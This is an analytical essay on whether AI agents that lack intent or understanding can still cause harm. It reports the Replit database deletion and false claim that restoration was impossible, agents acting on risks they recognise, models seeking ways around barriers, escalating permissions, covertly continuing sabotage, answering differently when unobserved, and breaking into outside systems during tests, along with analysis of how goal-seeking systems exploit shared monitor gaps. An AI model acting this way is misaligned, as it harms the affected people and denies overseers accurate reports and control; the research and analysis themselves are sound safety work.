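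An agent gives weight to a loss if the loss can change its decision. It may still cause the loss, just as a careful administrator sometimes deletes a live database for good reason. We could test for this weight by giving the same agent one database with a backup and one without. If it is no more hesitant to delete the second, the permanence of the loss doesn't influence what it does.

The remedies differ too. A trial run on a copy would expose a wrong prediction, and clear labels or separate passwords would help an agent that confuses two databases. More information does little to stop an agent that already knows what will happen and proceeds anyway.

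### The octopus and the board game

Some sceptics raise a more basic objection, that a system that has learned only from text has no access to what the text is about. *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), by the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, makes the best-known case for this. In their thought experiment, two people on separate desert islands exchange messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable and learns which messages tend to follow which, without ever seeing the things they describe. It then cuts the cable and answers in place of one islander. It manages small talk, but when the other islander reports a bear attack and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it has nothing useful to offer. Bender and Koller conclude that the form of language does not determine what speakers mean by it, so training on form alone cannot teach meaning.

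The octopus argument has held up poorly as a forecast about behaviour. Language models now give sensible advice about bears, and about deleting databases, because their training text contains plenty about both. The argument doesn't depend on the forecast, since an octopus that had intercepted a manual about bears might still not know what a bear is. But its premise that a system learns only from text fits fewer systems than it did in 2020. Many agents now process images as well as text, and are trained partly by trying actions that succeed or fail.

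The main reply is that predicting text well may require a model to build an internal picture of whatever produced the text. Kenneth Li and colleagues tested this in 2022 with the board game Othello. They trained a small language model on lists of moves, without showing it a board or the rules, and it learned to propose legal moves almost every time. The researchers could then work out which squares held which colour from the activity inside the network. When they altered this internal record of the board, the model switched to moves that were legal on the altered board, so it was using the record to choose its moves. The computer scientist Andrew Ng wrote in 2023 that this work was "a compelling demonstration" that language models build world models, and that they therefore understand the world to some extent. *Beyond World Models* (2025) quotes Ng's passage as an example of a common view,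 which the paper then questions.

The real world is less orderly than Othello, which has 64 squares and fixed rules. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a model on taxi routes through Manhattan. It gave almost faultless directions, but the street map reconstructed from its answers contained roads that do not exist, and its directions became much worse when the researchers forced detours. An agent that has learned how database work usually goes could fail in the same way when something unusual happens.

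Papers from 2025 and 2026 argue more about what having an internal world model would show than about whether language models have one. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) calls a world model "a representation without a practice". It holds that words get their meaning from shared human practices of using and justifying them, so a richer internal model brings a system no closer to meaning. *Three-in-One World Model* (2026), a study of marketing, takes Bender and Koller's argument as a reason to build explicit world models instead of relying on text prediction. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has long favoured systems with such models. In 2022 he gave driving as an example of a task at which machines fell far short of people, but driverless taxis now carry paying passengers. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a framework in which whether a model understands depends on how understanding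 is defined. A model that performs well enough understands by an ability-based definition, but it may not by a model-based definition if its internal representations are poor.

The dispute is therefore still open, and it is partly about definitions. It also matters little to the case of the shop's database. The view in *Asymmetric Communication* would apply even to an agent that foresaw every consequence of the deletion. An agent with a complete world model would be able to predict the consequences and perhaps recognize them, but its model could include the fact that customers will lose their orders without that fact influencing its next command.

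### Testing agents on harm they could foresee

Experiments on agents performing tasks give more direct evidence. In *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) started with 328 records of agents taking risky actions with simulated tools, such as deleting files to free space on a full disk without checking whether anyone needed them. They turned each record into three tests for nine models, most of them from 2024 and early 2025.

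| What the model had to do | Average pass rate | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether a short summary of the action describes a risk | Over 98% | Over 98% for every model |
| Say whether the full record of commands and results shows a risk | 78.2% | 60.3–88.4% |
| Take over just before the risky step and act safely | 13.3% | 4.8–25.6% |

The last figure does not show that agents usually do harm, because Tang and colleagues chose situations in which agents had already gone wrong, and an automatic evaluator passed only behaviour that earned the top safety score. The first figure overstates the model's ability to recognise danger. Every scenario was risky, so a model that answered "yes" to everything would have scored 100 per cent, and the summary had already picked out the detail that mattered. The drop from 78 to 13 per cent is harder to attribute to the test's design, since the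 model had much the same details both times.

Part of the reason seems to be that the instructions didn't prompt the models to consider safety. When the researchers added safety guidelines, the share of safe behaviour rose from 18.3 to 55.2 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 15.6 to 69.2 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. People have similar lapses, as when someone who would never choose to leave an iron on walks out of the house without thinking about it.

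Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *Just Do It!?*, gave nine models 90 tasks on a simulated desktop computer. In one task, the user asks the agent to run a script that tidies a folder. The folder contains two scripts, and agents often guessed by name and ran one without opening it, which deleted all the files. In another, the user asks for 20,000 gigabytes of disk space that the machine doesn't have. Some agents kept trying increasingly powerful commands and sometimes left the machine unable to start. On average, the models set out to pursue the goal regardless of such problems in 80.8 per cent of tasks and completed the undesired action in 41.3 per cent.

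Shayegani and colleagues refined the tasks until they reliably produced this behaviour, so these rates are weak evidence of how often it occurs in ordinary use. The differences between models are more informative. Claude Opus 4 began acting blindly in 63.3 per cent of tasks and DeepSeek-R1 in 95.5 per cent. The small model Llama-3.2-11B did so in 88.8 per cent but completed the harm in only 17.7 per cent, apparently because it lacked the ability to finish.

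Some of these failures come from gaps in agents' foresight. Many agents plan by simulating the outcome of each option. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (2026), which used a simulated household, suggests that much of the benefit of doing so comes from restating what the agent already knows. An agent that trusts an optimistic simulation may also take a step whose preconditions do not hold. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) tests whether agents foresee that merely reading something can remove an option they will need later, much as opening a sealed package can end the right to return it.

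Neither Tang's results nor Shayegani's show what happens to a model's knowledge of a risk when the model moves from judging to acting. The knowledge might fade, or it might remain but have no influence. *Says Block, Still Acts* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined the internals of three mid-sized models with public weights. The models worked in fictional offices where a policy forbade an action that was technically possible. A model might say the action should be blocked when asked for a verdict, then prefer that action when choosing what to do.

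Chen and colleagues trained a simple detector on the models' internal activity while the models were giving verdicts, then applied it unchanged while they were choosing actions. Given one forbidden and one permitted case, the detector ranked them correctly 76 to 88 per cent of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The internal activity therefore still carried information about which cases were forbidden when the models were choosing actions. The researchers then altered this activity to push the verdict strongly towards "block", but this shifted the models' preference between actions only 1 to 4 per cent as much as an alteration aimed at the action itself.

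The result comes from scored preferences between candidate commands, not from agents operating a computer, and larger models may differ. One exception was that the preferred action shifted strongly when the written verdict changed from "allow" to "block", though this test was reported for only one model. Even so, the result is the clearest evidence that a system can have the knowledge it needs without giving it weight.

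Developers test agents in simulations and worry that the agents can tell, so there is some evidence on how well models recognise what is real. The UK AI Security Institute showed Claude Mythos 5 pairs of records, one from real use and one an artificial copy. When asked, it picked out the real one 84 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for the earlier Claude Opus 4.7. Andon Labs, a testing company, had Claude Fable 5, the public version of the same model, run a simulated vending-machine business. According to Anthropic, the model called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" and then pursued it. It also reasoned that it could skip paying a customer, "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". The customers were simulated, but a system that relaxes its standards when it judges a situation to be unreal may also do so in a real situation that it mistakes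 for a simulation. In the Institute's test, Mythos 5 chose wrongly about one time in six, even with the real record and the copy side by side.

Newer models have replaced those in the 2025 studies, and their records differ. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, where every task could be completed safely. GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unauthorised or harmful outcome in 18.8 per cent of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 3.4 per cent. For destructive actions alone, the figures were 2.9 and 0.0 per cent. By contrast, Anthropic's Mythos 5, its most capable model at the time, acted destructively more often than Claude Opus 4.8 in a test built from coding sessions that had already gone wrong, and its destructive actions tended to affect more people's work. Anthropic adds that such behaviour remained rare, with 1 to 2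 per cent of sessions flagged. Tang and colleagues had found no link between a model's general capability and the gap between how well it spots risks and how well it avoids them. The 2026 figures fit that finding, and suggest that the gap depends more on what developers train for than on general capability.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building software with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs code for users. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nothing should change, and SFist (2025) reports a standing instruction to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". The agent deleted the live database anyway, then told Lemkin that restoring an earlier version was impossible. In posts reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that the restoration worked.

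When Lemkin pressed for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking", as Tom's Hardware reports, and it rated the damage at 95 out of 100. Its explanation is poor evidence of what went wrong, because a language model asked to explain an earlier action can produce a plausible story whether or not it is true. This agent had already been wrong about a simpler matter, whether the data could be recovered. According to Fortune (2025), Lemkin suspected that it either made up that answer or did not know about the recovery options.

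Any of the three abilities may have failed, and it is unclear from the public reports which did. The agent may have expected its command to do less than it did, mistaken the live database for a development copy, or given the freeze less weight than the task. Replit's remedies did not depend on knowing which. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced better recovery, a mode in which the agent can plan changes without making them, and the automatic separation of development and live databases, so that an agent without access to the live data could not delete it, however little it understood.

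### Why the gap matters more than the word

Suppose a regulator allowed AI agents to manage databases only if they "understood the consequences of their actions". If an examiner tested this by asking questions, every model that Tang and colleagues tested would answer over 98 per cent correctly, then act unsafely in most of the situations the questions described. An examiner who accepted the argument of *Asymmetric Communication* would fail every agent, including one that had never damaged anything. Neither examiner would distinguish the more dangerous systems from the less dangerous ones. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, finds a similar problem in publishers' AI policies, whose wording can conflate different claims about what models do, including claims about "understanding".

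Two examiners can measure the gap between answering and acting and roughly agree on it, even if one of them thinks the machine understands nothing. To narrow the gap, Tang and colleagues added a checker to each agent, which reviewed every proposed action and could send it back. The checker was the same language model in a separate role, given a short summary of the agent's plan. Safe behaviour rose from 18.3 to 79.6 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and from 4.9 to 45.4 per cent for Llama-3.1-70B. The underlying model had learned nothing new, so it understood no more than before, but its judgement could now stop an action. This fits the warning from Chen and colleagues that better recognition of danger may not be enough unless it also controls what the agent does.

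There is a reasonable case for keeping the word "understanding". A person who understands why live data matters will usually protect it in circumstances that no trainer thought of, whereas a system that has only learned to avoid a list of known mistakes may fail at the first unfamiliar one. If "understanding" means this kind of reliability, policymakers should care about it, and testers can examine it directly by observing behaviour in new situations. OpenAI did so with a test it built only after GPT-6 Astra had finished training, in which an agent meets a barrier, such as being refused access, while working on a task. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64 per cent of runs and Astra in 19 per cent. The stakes were mostly low, and OpenAI cautions that good results in its tests do not establish that the model will respect restrictions elsewhere,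 partly because models sometimes recognise that they are being tested.

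## Can a system without intent or understanding still cause serious harm?

Even if present AI systems had no intent and no grasp of consequences, they could still do a great deal of damage, as much simpler machines already have. Between 1985 and 1987, the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine with no intent or understanding, gave six patients massive overdoses of radiation, and some of them died. One of its software errors appeared only when an operator corrected an entry quickly. Its designers had relied on software instead of the physical interlocks that protected patients on an earlier model.

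The capability argument generalises from cases like this one:

1. How much harm a system causes depends on what it does.
2. What it does depends on its abilities, its access to tools and data, and its instructions.
3. None of these requires a will to do harm.
4. So a system can cause serious harm without intending any.

The argument applies less well to understanding than to intent, because some kinds of harm require part of what people call understanding. For example, a system that could predict nothing about its own actions couldn't carry out a complicated cyberattack. But these harms don't require the rest of understanding, since an agent can predict a loss accurately and give it no weight.

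The argument shows only that serious harm is possible. That is enough to show that a system isn't safe just because it lacks intent, but not that serious harm is likely. Premise 2 is also incomplete, because two systems with the same abilities, access and instructions may behave differently if training has given them different propensities.

### Wiener's bottle factory and Russell's fixed objectives

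In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) disputed the comforting belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. Norbert Wiener was the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. His main evidence was a draughts program that reviewed its past games and changed how much importance it gave to each feature of a position. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat the person who had programmed it. Wiener concluded that machines can go beyond some of their designers' limitations, and may then be "both effective and dangerous".

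Wiener thought much of the danger came from speed. An off switch is useful only to someone who knows when to press it, and a fast machine may finish before anyone has understood what it is doing. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand up because they receive no signals about where their limbs are. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before the owner learned that production should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener advised making sure that the purpose we put into a machine is "the purpose which we really desire".

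Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave the argument its best-known modern form. In the 2019 article *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, he blames AI researchers' standard model, in which engineers give a machine a fixed objective and then make it better at achieving that objective. People cannot state everything they care about, so a more competent machine does more damage to whatever they left out of the objective. Russell locates the danger in machines' competence and, as Wladawsky-Berger (2022) reports, sees no need to assume that they get out of control through some "emergent consciousness".

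The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected that a program clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of a goal would surely understand the problems it was causing. Russell replied that it might well be aware of them, but they would be "none of its concern" if its objective did not mention them. Brooks's objection assumes that a system that predicts a harm will also take that harm into account when choosing what to do. The experiments in which models judged that an action should be blocked and then preferred it anyway suggest that this assumption is unreliable.

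### Misuse, accidents and badly stated goals

In misuse, a person with harmful intent uses the system's skill. Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) recount in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* that in April 2026 Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected defenders because the model could find and exploit serious software flaws. An attacker could use such a model even if it had no aims of its own. A complete lack of aims might even make misuse easier, because under the behavioural definition of intent, a model that reliably refuses to help with an attack is already pursuing something its user did not ask for.

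Accidents can happen without anyone intending harm. Verma and Tkeshelashvili, writing for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, describe an early version of Mythos Preview that was supposed to end one evaluation job but also shut down several others. They point out that failures of control like this can happen without strong evidence that a model has a coherent hidden goal.

A system can also do harm by pursuing exactly the goal it was given. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) collects some small examples, including a simulated agent that was rewarded for minimising the number of dry tomatoes it could see and learned to put a bucket over its head. Russell gives a more alarming example, in which someone asks a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible and the system gives every living person tumours in order to run more trials.

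The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that a modern system would take an instruction so literally. When he put the cancer case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, it rejected the idea and said its goal would be to save lives and reduce suffering. This is good evidence that the model could interpret the request sensibly, but weaker evidence of how an agent would act, because Tang and colleagues found that a model can recognise a risk when asked about it and still act unsafely. Literal interpretation may therefore be a smaller problem than in Wiener's day, but the problem of weight remains.

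A more capable system can be more dangerous even when it is better behaved. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as both its best-aligned model so far and the one with the greatest alignment-related risk. It compared the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients on much harder climbs. Verma and Tkeshelashvili object to this analogy because climbers choose their risks, while the public is more like passengers on a plane. Their objection concerns consent, and greater capability can still outweigh better behavior. A model that fails half as often as its predecessor but does ten times as much damage when it fails has five times the expected harm.

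### Would a machine with no drive for power seek it anyway?

The best-known reply to fears of a robot uprising is Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), by the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador. They argue that people associate intelligence with dominance because the two went together in primate evolution. Natural selection gave animals a survival instinct, but AI systems did not evolve that way and have no such instinct unless someone builds it in. Even among intelligent animals, dominance is not universal, since female Asian elephants cooperate closely without a clear hierarchy. Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots* similarly traces the fear to a "muzzy conception of intelligence" that owes too much to the idea of a will to power.

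LeCun and Zador expect people to turn AI into weapons, and they list failures in life-critical applications among its real risks, so they accept most of the capability argument. They complain that talk of a takeover distracts from these risks. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, makes a similar complaint about the public alarm of September 2026, arguing that the metaphors people use for AI misdirect their concern.

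The usual answer to LeCun and Zador is instrumental convergence, the idea that some intermediate aims are useful for a very wide range of final goals. Staying switched on, acquiring money and keeping options open are standard examples.

Russell made this point to LeCun in an online debate about the article, using a coffee-fetching robot like the one in Ward and colleagues' example. Suppose the robot's only reward is 1 for fetching the coffee, and there is a 1 per cent chance that a person will switch it off before it succeeds. The robot can also press a button that disables the person. Its expected reward is 0.99 if it doesn't press the button and 1 if it does, so the best plan includes pressing the button, even though nobody built in a survival instinct.

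LeCun replied that any sensible designer would add a safeguard to the objective, just as car makers include brakes. A penalty of anything over 0.01 for pressing the button would be enough in this example, but the designer would have to think of the button first. Russell pointed out that Facebook, where LeCun worked, had once maximised clicks and later abandoned that objective because it was the wrong one. LeCun took the same history as evidence that people correct bad objectives when side effects appear. They disagreed about whether people will notice a mistake while they can still correct it, which was also Wiener's worry.

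Thorstad argues that the case for instrumental convergence conflates several claims. Power may be useful for many goals, but it doesn't follow that agents with those goals will pursue it, let alone to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Thorstad could use money for many things but would not rob a bank, even with a guarantee of getting away with it, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too.

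Several researchers have tried to close this gap with mathematics. The best-known theorem, which Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021, works by counting possible goals. Suppose a robot can either shut down, which leaves it in one permanent state, or enter a room where it can settle into any of three other states. If we know nothing about its goals, each of the four states is equally likely to be the one it values most, so we should expect it to enter the room three times out of four. The theorem extends this counting to much more complicated environments.

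Thorstad accepts the theorem but not what people infer from it. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. The same method of counting would then imply that most agents choose Dreamland. Either adding Dreamland is an easy fix for the danger, or counting possible goals is a poor guide to what agents will do. Developers also don't pick goals at random, just as someone who helps an old lady across the street isn't lucky to have avoided robbing her, however many crimes they could have committed instead.

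This is a serious objection to the theorem as a forecast, but it relies on training to produce roughly the right values. In the o3 experiments, training without a safety stage drew a model towards its grader instead, though that is still very far from a wish to disempower humanity.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) defends part of the thesis that they will. Tarsney argues that power is useful for most goals, but that we often cannot say which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing what it wants. For example, whether a medical degree or a pilot's licence gives someone more power depends on what they hope to do. The thesis predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, but present agents don't have that chance.

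The behaviour of AI systems gives some support to a modest version of instrumental convergence. Verma and Tkeshelashvili list cases from Anthropic's documentation in which Mythos Preview searched for credentials and gave itself wider permissions while working on assigned tasks. These cases are enough to counter the claim that systems will acquire resources or access only if someone builds in a desire for them. The catastrophic version needs evidence about what particular systems value and how strongly, which neither the theorem nor these cases provide.

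### Limiting power instead of capability

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing, but deny that power has to increase with them. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, they define power as the ability to modify one's environment. They describe a path in which greater capability gives a system more power, and more power can lead to a loss of control. People who worry about superintelligence tend to assume that nobody can stop capable systems from gaining power, so they try to give those systems the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power.

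Many methods for limiting such harm come from ordinary engineering. Under the principle of least privilege, a system gets only the access its task requires, as in Replit's separation of development and live databases. Designers can also make actions reversible, or install circuit breakers that stop a system automatically when it crosses a safety threshold. An inspector can check a list of permissions without answering any question about the model's mind. Unlike the capability thresholds in some safety frameworks, these limits can restrict a model that has modest capabilities but too much access.

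The approach depends on companies being willing to withhold power from AI systems, which may lose them business. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that carelessness can also be expensive, and that regulation should deal with the cases where it isn't. They cite Cruise, a self-driving car company that fell behind its rival Waymo partly because it lost its licence. But they exclude military AI from their analysis, and they concede that an agent controlling almost every consumer device could cause a catastrophic loss of data, which the company's later bankruptcy would not make up for.

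A second difficulty is that a capable system may gain access that nobody meant to give it, as happened in the break-ins of 2026. Least privilege works only as well as the barriers that enforce it, and AI systems are getting better at finding weaknesses in such barriers.

Narayanan and Kapoor have kept the framework but now state its limits more openly. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) treats alignment as one part of a broad set of defences and calls for more attention to resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Narayanan and Kapoor still have doubts about emergency measures, and the Berkman Klein Center's *Do AI Risks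 Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) announces an essay in which they set out the downsides of such intervention.

### Why an aim changes the odds

Intent still matters to risk, because safeguards that work well against faults may work badly against a system that is trying to achieve something. Unlike a fault such as a worn brake, such a system may keep trying different ways around a safeguard until one works, as a burglar does with doors and windows.

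Suppose a harmful action must get past two safeguards, such as a permission check and a monitor, and each of them misses 1 per cent of harmful actions. The chance that both miss the same action is

P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first has failed)

If two safeguards each fail in 1 per cent of cases and their failures are independent, both fail once in 10,000 cases. But if they share some blind spots, and the system's behaviour tends to fall within them, the second safeguard is much more likely to fail when the first does.

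| How the failures are related | First safeguard fails | Second fails, given that the first has | Both fail | Harmful actions that get through, per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent faults | 1% | 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| Some shared gaps | 1% | 20% | 1 in 500 | 2,000 |
| A system that seeks out shared gaps | 1% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 1 in 100 | Nearly 10,000 |

The safeguards are equally good in every row when tested one at a time, but their combined protection differs by a factor of about 100. Over 100 separate attempts, the chance of at least one success rises to about 1 per cent in the first row and about 63 per cent in the last.

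Even the last row may be too optimistic. The 1 per cent figure comes from a sample of harmful actions, and a system that chooses among many possible actions may favour ones the sample did not include. It may also adjust after a blocked attempt, making later attempts more likely to succeed.

A system doesn't need conscious intent to get past safety checks. Bacteria have no aims, but when doctors treat an infection with two antibiotics, any rare cell that resists both will survive and multiply. Training can have a similar effect on a model if it strengthens whatever behaviour gets past a check. The intent that changes the odds of harm is behavioural, meaning that a system adapts its actions to secure an outcome.

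Even if a system lacks intent, engineers need evidence that its two monitors fail independently before they multiply the monitors' failure rates to estimate how often both will fail. Two monitors built on the same language model may overlook the same things, and one power cut can disable both.

Some evidence suggests that current agents look for gaps. In OpenAI's test with barriers, GPT-5.6 Sol did so, as did GPT-6 Astra less often. Verma and Tkeshelashvili report that when the UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview for sabotage, the model did not begin any during an ordinary research task. When the test placed it partway through an act of sabotage, however, it continued at twice the rate of its predecessors, mostly covertly. Starting a model partway through sabotage is artificial, so this result is weak evidence of how often sabotage would occur in normal use. The concealment still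 matters for the calculation, because an action disguised from one monitor is more likely to get past another that looks for the same signs.

Testers can estimate which row of the table applies by having skilled people or other AI systems search for actions that defeat both safeguards. In a sample of ordinary errors, they would find shared gaps only by luck. If the safeguards failed independently at the rates above, a tester would need to try about 10,000 harmful actions to expect one that defeats both.

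## Can anyone check what a model intended or believed?

Investigators can replay a run with altered evidence to find out what would have made a model stop, but they still cannot directly observe what it believed. Anthropic learned this in 2026, when it blamed three intrusions by its models on a mistaken belief and withdrew that explanation about six weeks later.

### A false belief, then second thoughts

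On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test and reached Hugging Face's live systems. Anthropic then searched 141,006 records of its own cybersecurity tests, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a Claude model entered the systems of outside organisations. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine on a practice network and retrieve hidden data. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access.

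The July explanation was that the models mistook real systems for part of the exercise because they trusted the prompt. Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that connects a model to its tools). On this account, the models did not put their task ahead of anyone's interests, because they thought the targets were not real, and the remedy is mostly to seal the test environment properly.

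The evidence for the belief came from the models' chains of thought. For example, Claude Mythos 5 had published a malicious package in a public software library. Early in the run, it wrote that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then reasoned its way back to the view that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems it encountered gave the year as 2026, which was correct.

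By the end of August Anthropic was less sure. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) listed motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for a narrow task as causes alongside the operational failure, and left open how much the models had known. In September Anthropic conceded that it should not have made strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now attributed the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way favours continuing, and to recklessness, in which it pursues a task even when this could cause harm. In August, while assembling records for an outside review, the company had also found a fourth intrusion, from January. It then searched about 481 million records and found no other cases as serious.

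The two diagnoses need different remedies. A chain of thought that repeats "this is a simulation" is compatible with either, so Anthropic had to use other methods to tell them apart.

### What Mythos 5 wrote, answered and did

Anthropic first tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence. It showed separate copies of the model each result from the run on its own and asked whether that result came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79 per cent of the results probably real. During the run, the model had clearly labelled only about 1 per cent as signs of the real internet. It had described 72 per cent as part of the simulation and expressed no view on the other 27 per cent.

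This comparison is a little unfair to the model in the run. It sets spontaneous remarks against answers to a direct question, and the copies judged each result without the earlier context, which included a denial of internet access. Given that denial, a model may reasonably take a realistic result to be simulated. Still, the gap can't all be due to the model leaving its views unstated. If 79 per cent of the results looked real in isolation and the run treated 72 per cent as simulated, the two judgements must have conflicted on at least 51 per cent of them. The earlier context is also a weaker excuse when a model starts looking for money to pay for outside services, as Mythos 5 did, without systematically testing whether the internet was real.

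The investigators also questioned the model directly by cutting the record off at many points, inserting a question about effects on real systems, and sampling the answers. Shortly after Mythos 5 had committed to publishing the package, about 88 per cent of its answers acknowledged a possible real-world effect. The figure was about 15 per cent around 180 actions later, and near zero when the model published the package. Nothing the model had found in the meantime justified its growing confidence that publishing would have no real-world effect.

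Its answers also depended on who would supposedly read them. It acknowledged possible harm in 13 per cent of answers to the ordinary question, and in 27 per cent when the investigators described the question as a private note that operators wouldn't see. When it acknowledged some chance of harm and the investigators asked why it was continuing, it retracted the statement in 56 per cent of cases and stopped or scaled down its actions in only 7 per cent. In one exchange it put the chance that its target was real at 5 per cent, then lowered the figure to 2 per cent or less when pressed, and carried on.

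If a model gives contradictory answers, at least one of them is not an accurate report of a belief, but we can't tell which from the contradiction alone. Anthropic found that a vague "What's going on?" often drew a different reply from a pointed question about the internet. Any such question may also create the belief it is meant to detect, because a model that had never considered whether its target was real has to consider it once somebody asks.

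In resampling, investigators rewind a run to a chosen point, change what the model has seen, and let it continue many times, so they don't have to rely on the model's own account. This is close to the causal test of intent, which removes a possible reason for an act and checks whether the act still happens. If Mythos 5 went ahead only because it thought the internet was simulated, undermining that belief should have stopped it.

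Stronger signs that the target was real mostly didn't change what the model did. When the model was about to settle on its plan, these signs raised the share of continuations in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45 per cent. In one continuation it wrote that it was looking at either the real package index or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless". But when it was told explicitly that the machine was live on the public internet, it never used the original route, though in 22 per cent of continuations it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

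One could read the weak effect of the realism cues as showing that the model's stated belief was idle, and that it would have acted whatever it wrote. The result with the explicit statement counts against this. Mythos 5 did respond to the fact that its target was real, but only when nobody could doubt it. Suppose a demolition crew stops when it sees a person at a window but carries on after merely hearing voices inside. The crew cares whether the building is empty, and gives far too little weight to the chance that it isn't. That description fits Mythos 5 better than either a sincere mistake or complete indifference. (Whether a court could call it recklessness is a separate matter.)

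Another experiment suggests that a model may not have one settled view throughout a run that lasts many hours, so asking what it believed "during the run" may be the wrong question. The investigators inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90 per cent of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, in 40 per cent when three turns of its own activity followed the reminder, and never without a reminder. A consideration that controls the next action may have much less influence a few steps later.

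Resampling has weaknesses. An edited record may be unlike anything the model would actually encounter, and in longer replays another AI model has to make up the outside world's replies. Rewinding to the middle of a run also leaves the earlier misbehaviour in place, which may lead the model to continue it. Other language models graded most of the results, so Anthropic trusts differences between conditions more than any single rate.

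Finally, the company examined the network's internal activity with a natural language autoencoder, one of its interpretability tools, which turns the activity at a given moment into a paragraph of ordinary text. Mythos 5 explicitly called its surroundings simulated at 234 points in the run, and at 44 of them the tool's text indicated that they were real. This would come close to showing that the model was lying, but the tool can produce false descriptions. In about 4 per cent of the follow-up answers in which the model had declared its actions harmless, the tool also described the model as building a justification. But the model was writing an argument that its surroundings were simulated, so the tool may only have been describing what the model was writing.

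Anthropic treats the internal evidence as weak. It says it trusts chains of thought and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. The September investigation compared what the model wrote under different conditions, which avoided the July mistake of accepting the model's account as it stood. Such comparisons can be informative even if every individual statement is unreliable.

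### A model that stopped and a model that cared about permission

The most encouraging case in July involved an internal research model. Its assigned target shut down partway through the exercise, so it looked elsewhere. It reasoned at length about whether the internet was real, concluded that it had found a replica of the whole internet, and broke into an unrelated organisation's systems. Later it recognised the name of a real company and stopped on its own. Anthropic said at the time that this was consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but warned that three incidents were too few to be sure.

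Resampling suggests that the outcome was lucky. When the investigators replayed the run from the moment of recognition, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of replays. How much comfort to take from that depends on whether its decisions are independent. If every further ten actions gave it a fresh 5.5 per cent chance of stopping, the probability that it would still be going is

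after 100 actions: (1 − 0.055)^10 ≈ 0.57
after 500 actions: (1 − 0.055)^50 ≈ 0.06

The model would then almost certainly have stopped eventually, after doing much more damage. But a model that has found an argument for continuing may keep using it, and so could go on indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

The research model's behaviour did depend on whether the company was real, but only slightly. It never backed off when the investigators replaced the company's name with an invented one, and it always did when they inserted a statement that the company was real at the start of its reasoning. It also gave up readily when it had a way to do so. In another version, the instructions offered a command for ending a broken task without penalty, and the model used it in every replay within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. The fourth incident also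 suggests that a model may try to give up before it causes harm. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried eight times to abandon an impossible task, but the command didn't work, and the model ended up in a stranger's systems.

Claude Opus 4.7 had looked worst in July, because it recognised that it was attacking a real company, whose name was almost the same as the fictional target's, and carried on. In follow-up questions, the model agreed 89 per cent of the time that the company was real and claimed 75 per cent of the time to have authorisation. The replays show that its conduct was consistent with its stated belief on this point.

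| Model | What the investigators changed | What the model then did |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Added stronger signs that the internet was real | Acted outside the test about as often as before |
| Mythos 5 | Stated outright that the machine was live on the public internet | Abandoned the original route; looked for a simulated one in 22% of replays |
| Research model | Replaced the real company's name with an invented one | Backed off in 0% of replays, down from 5.5% |
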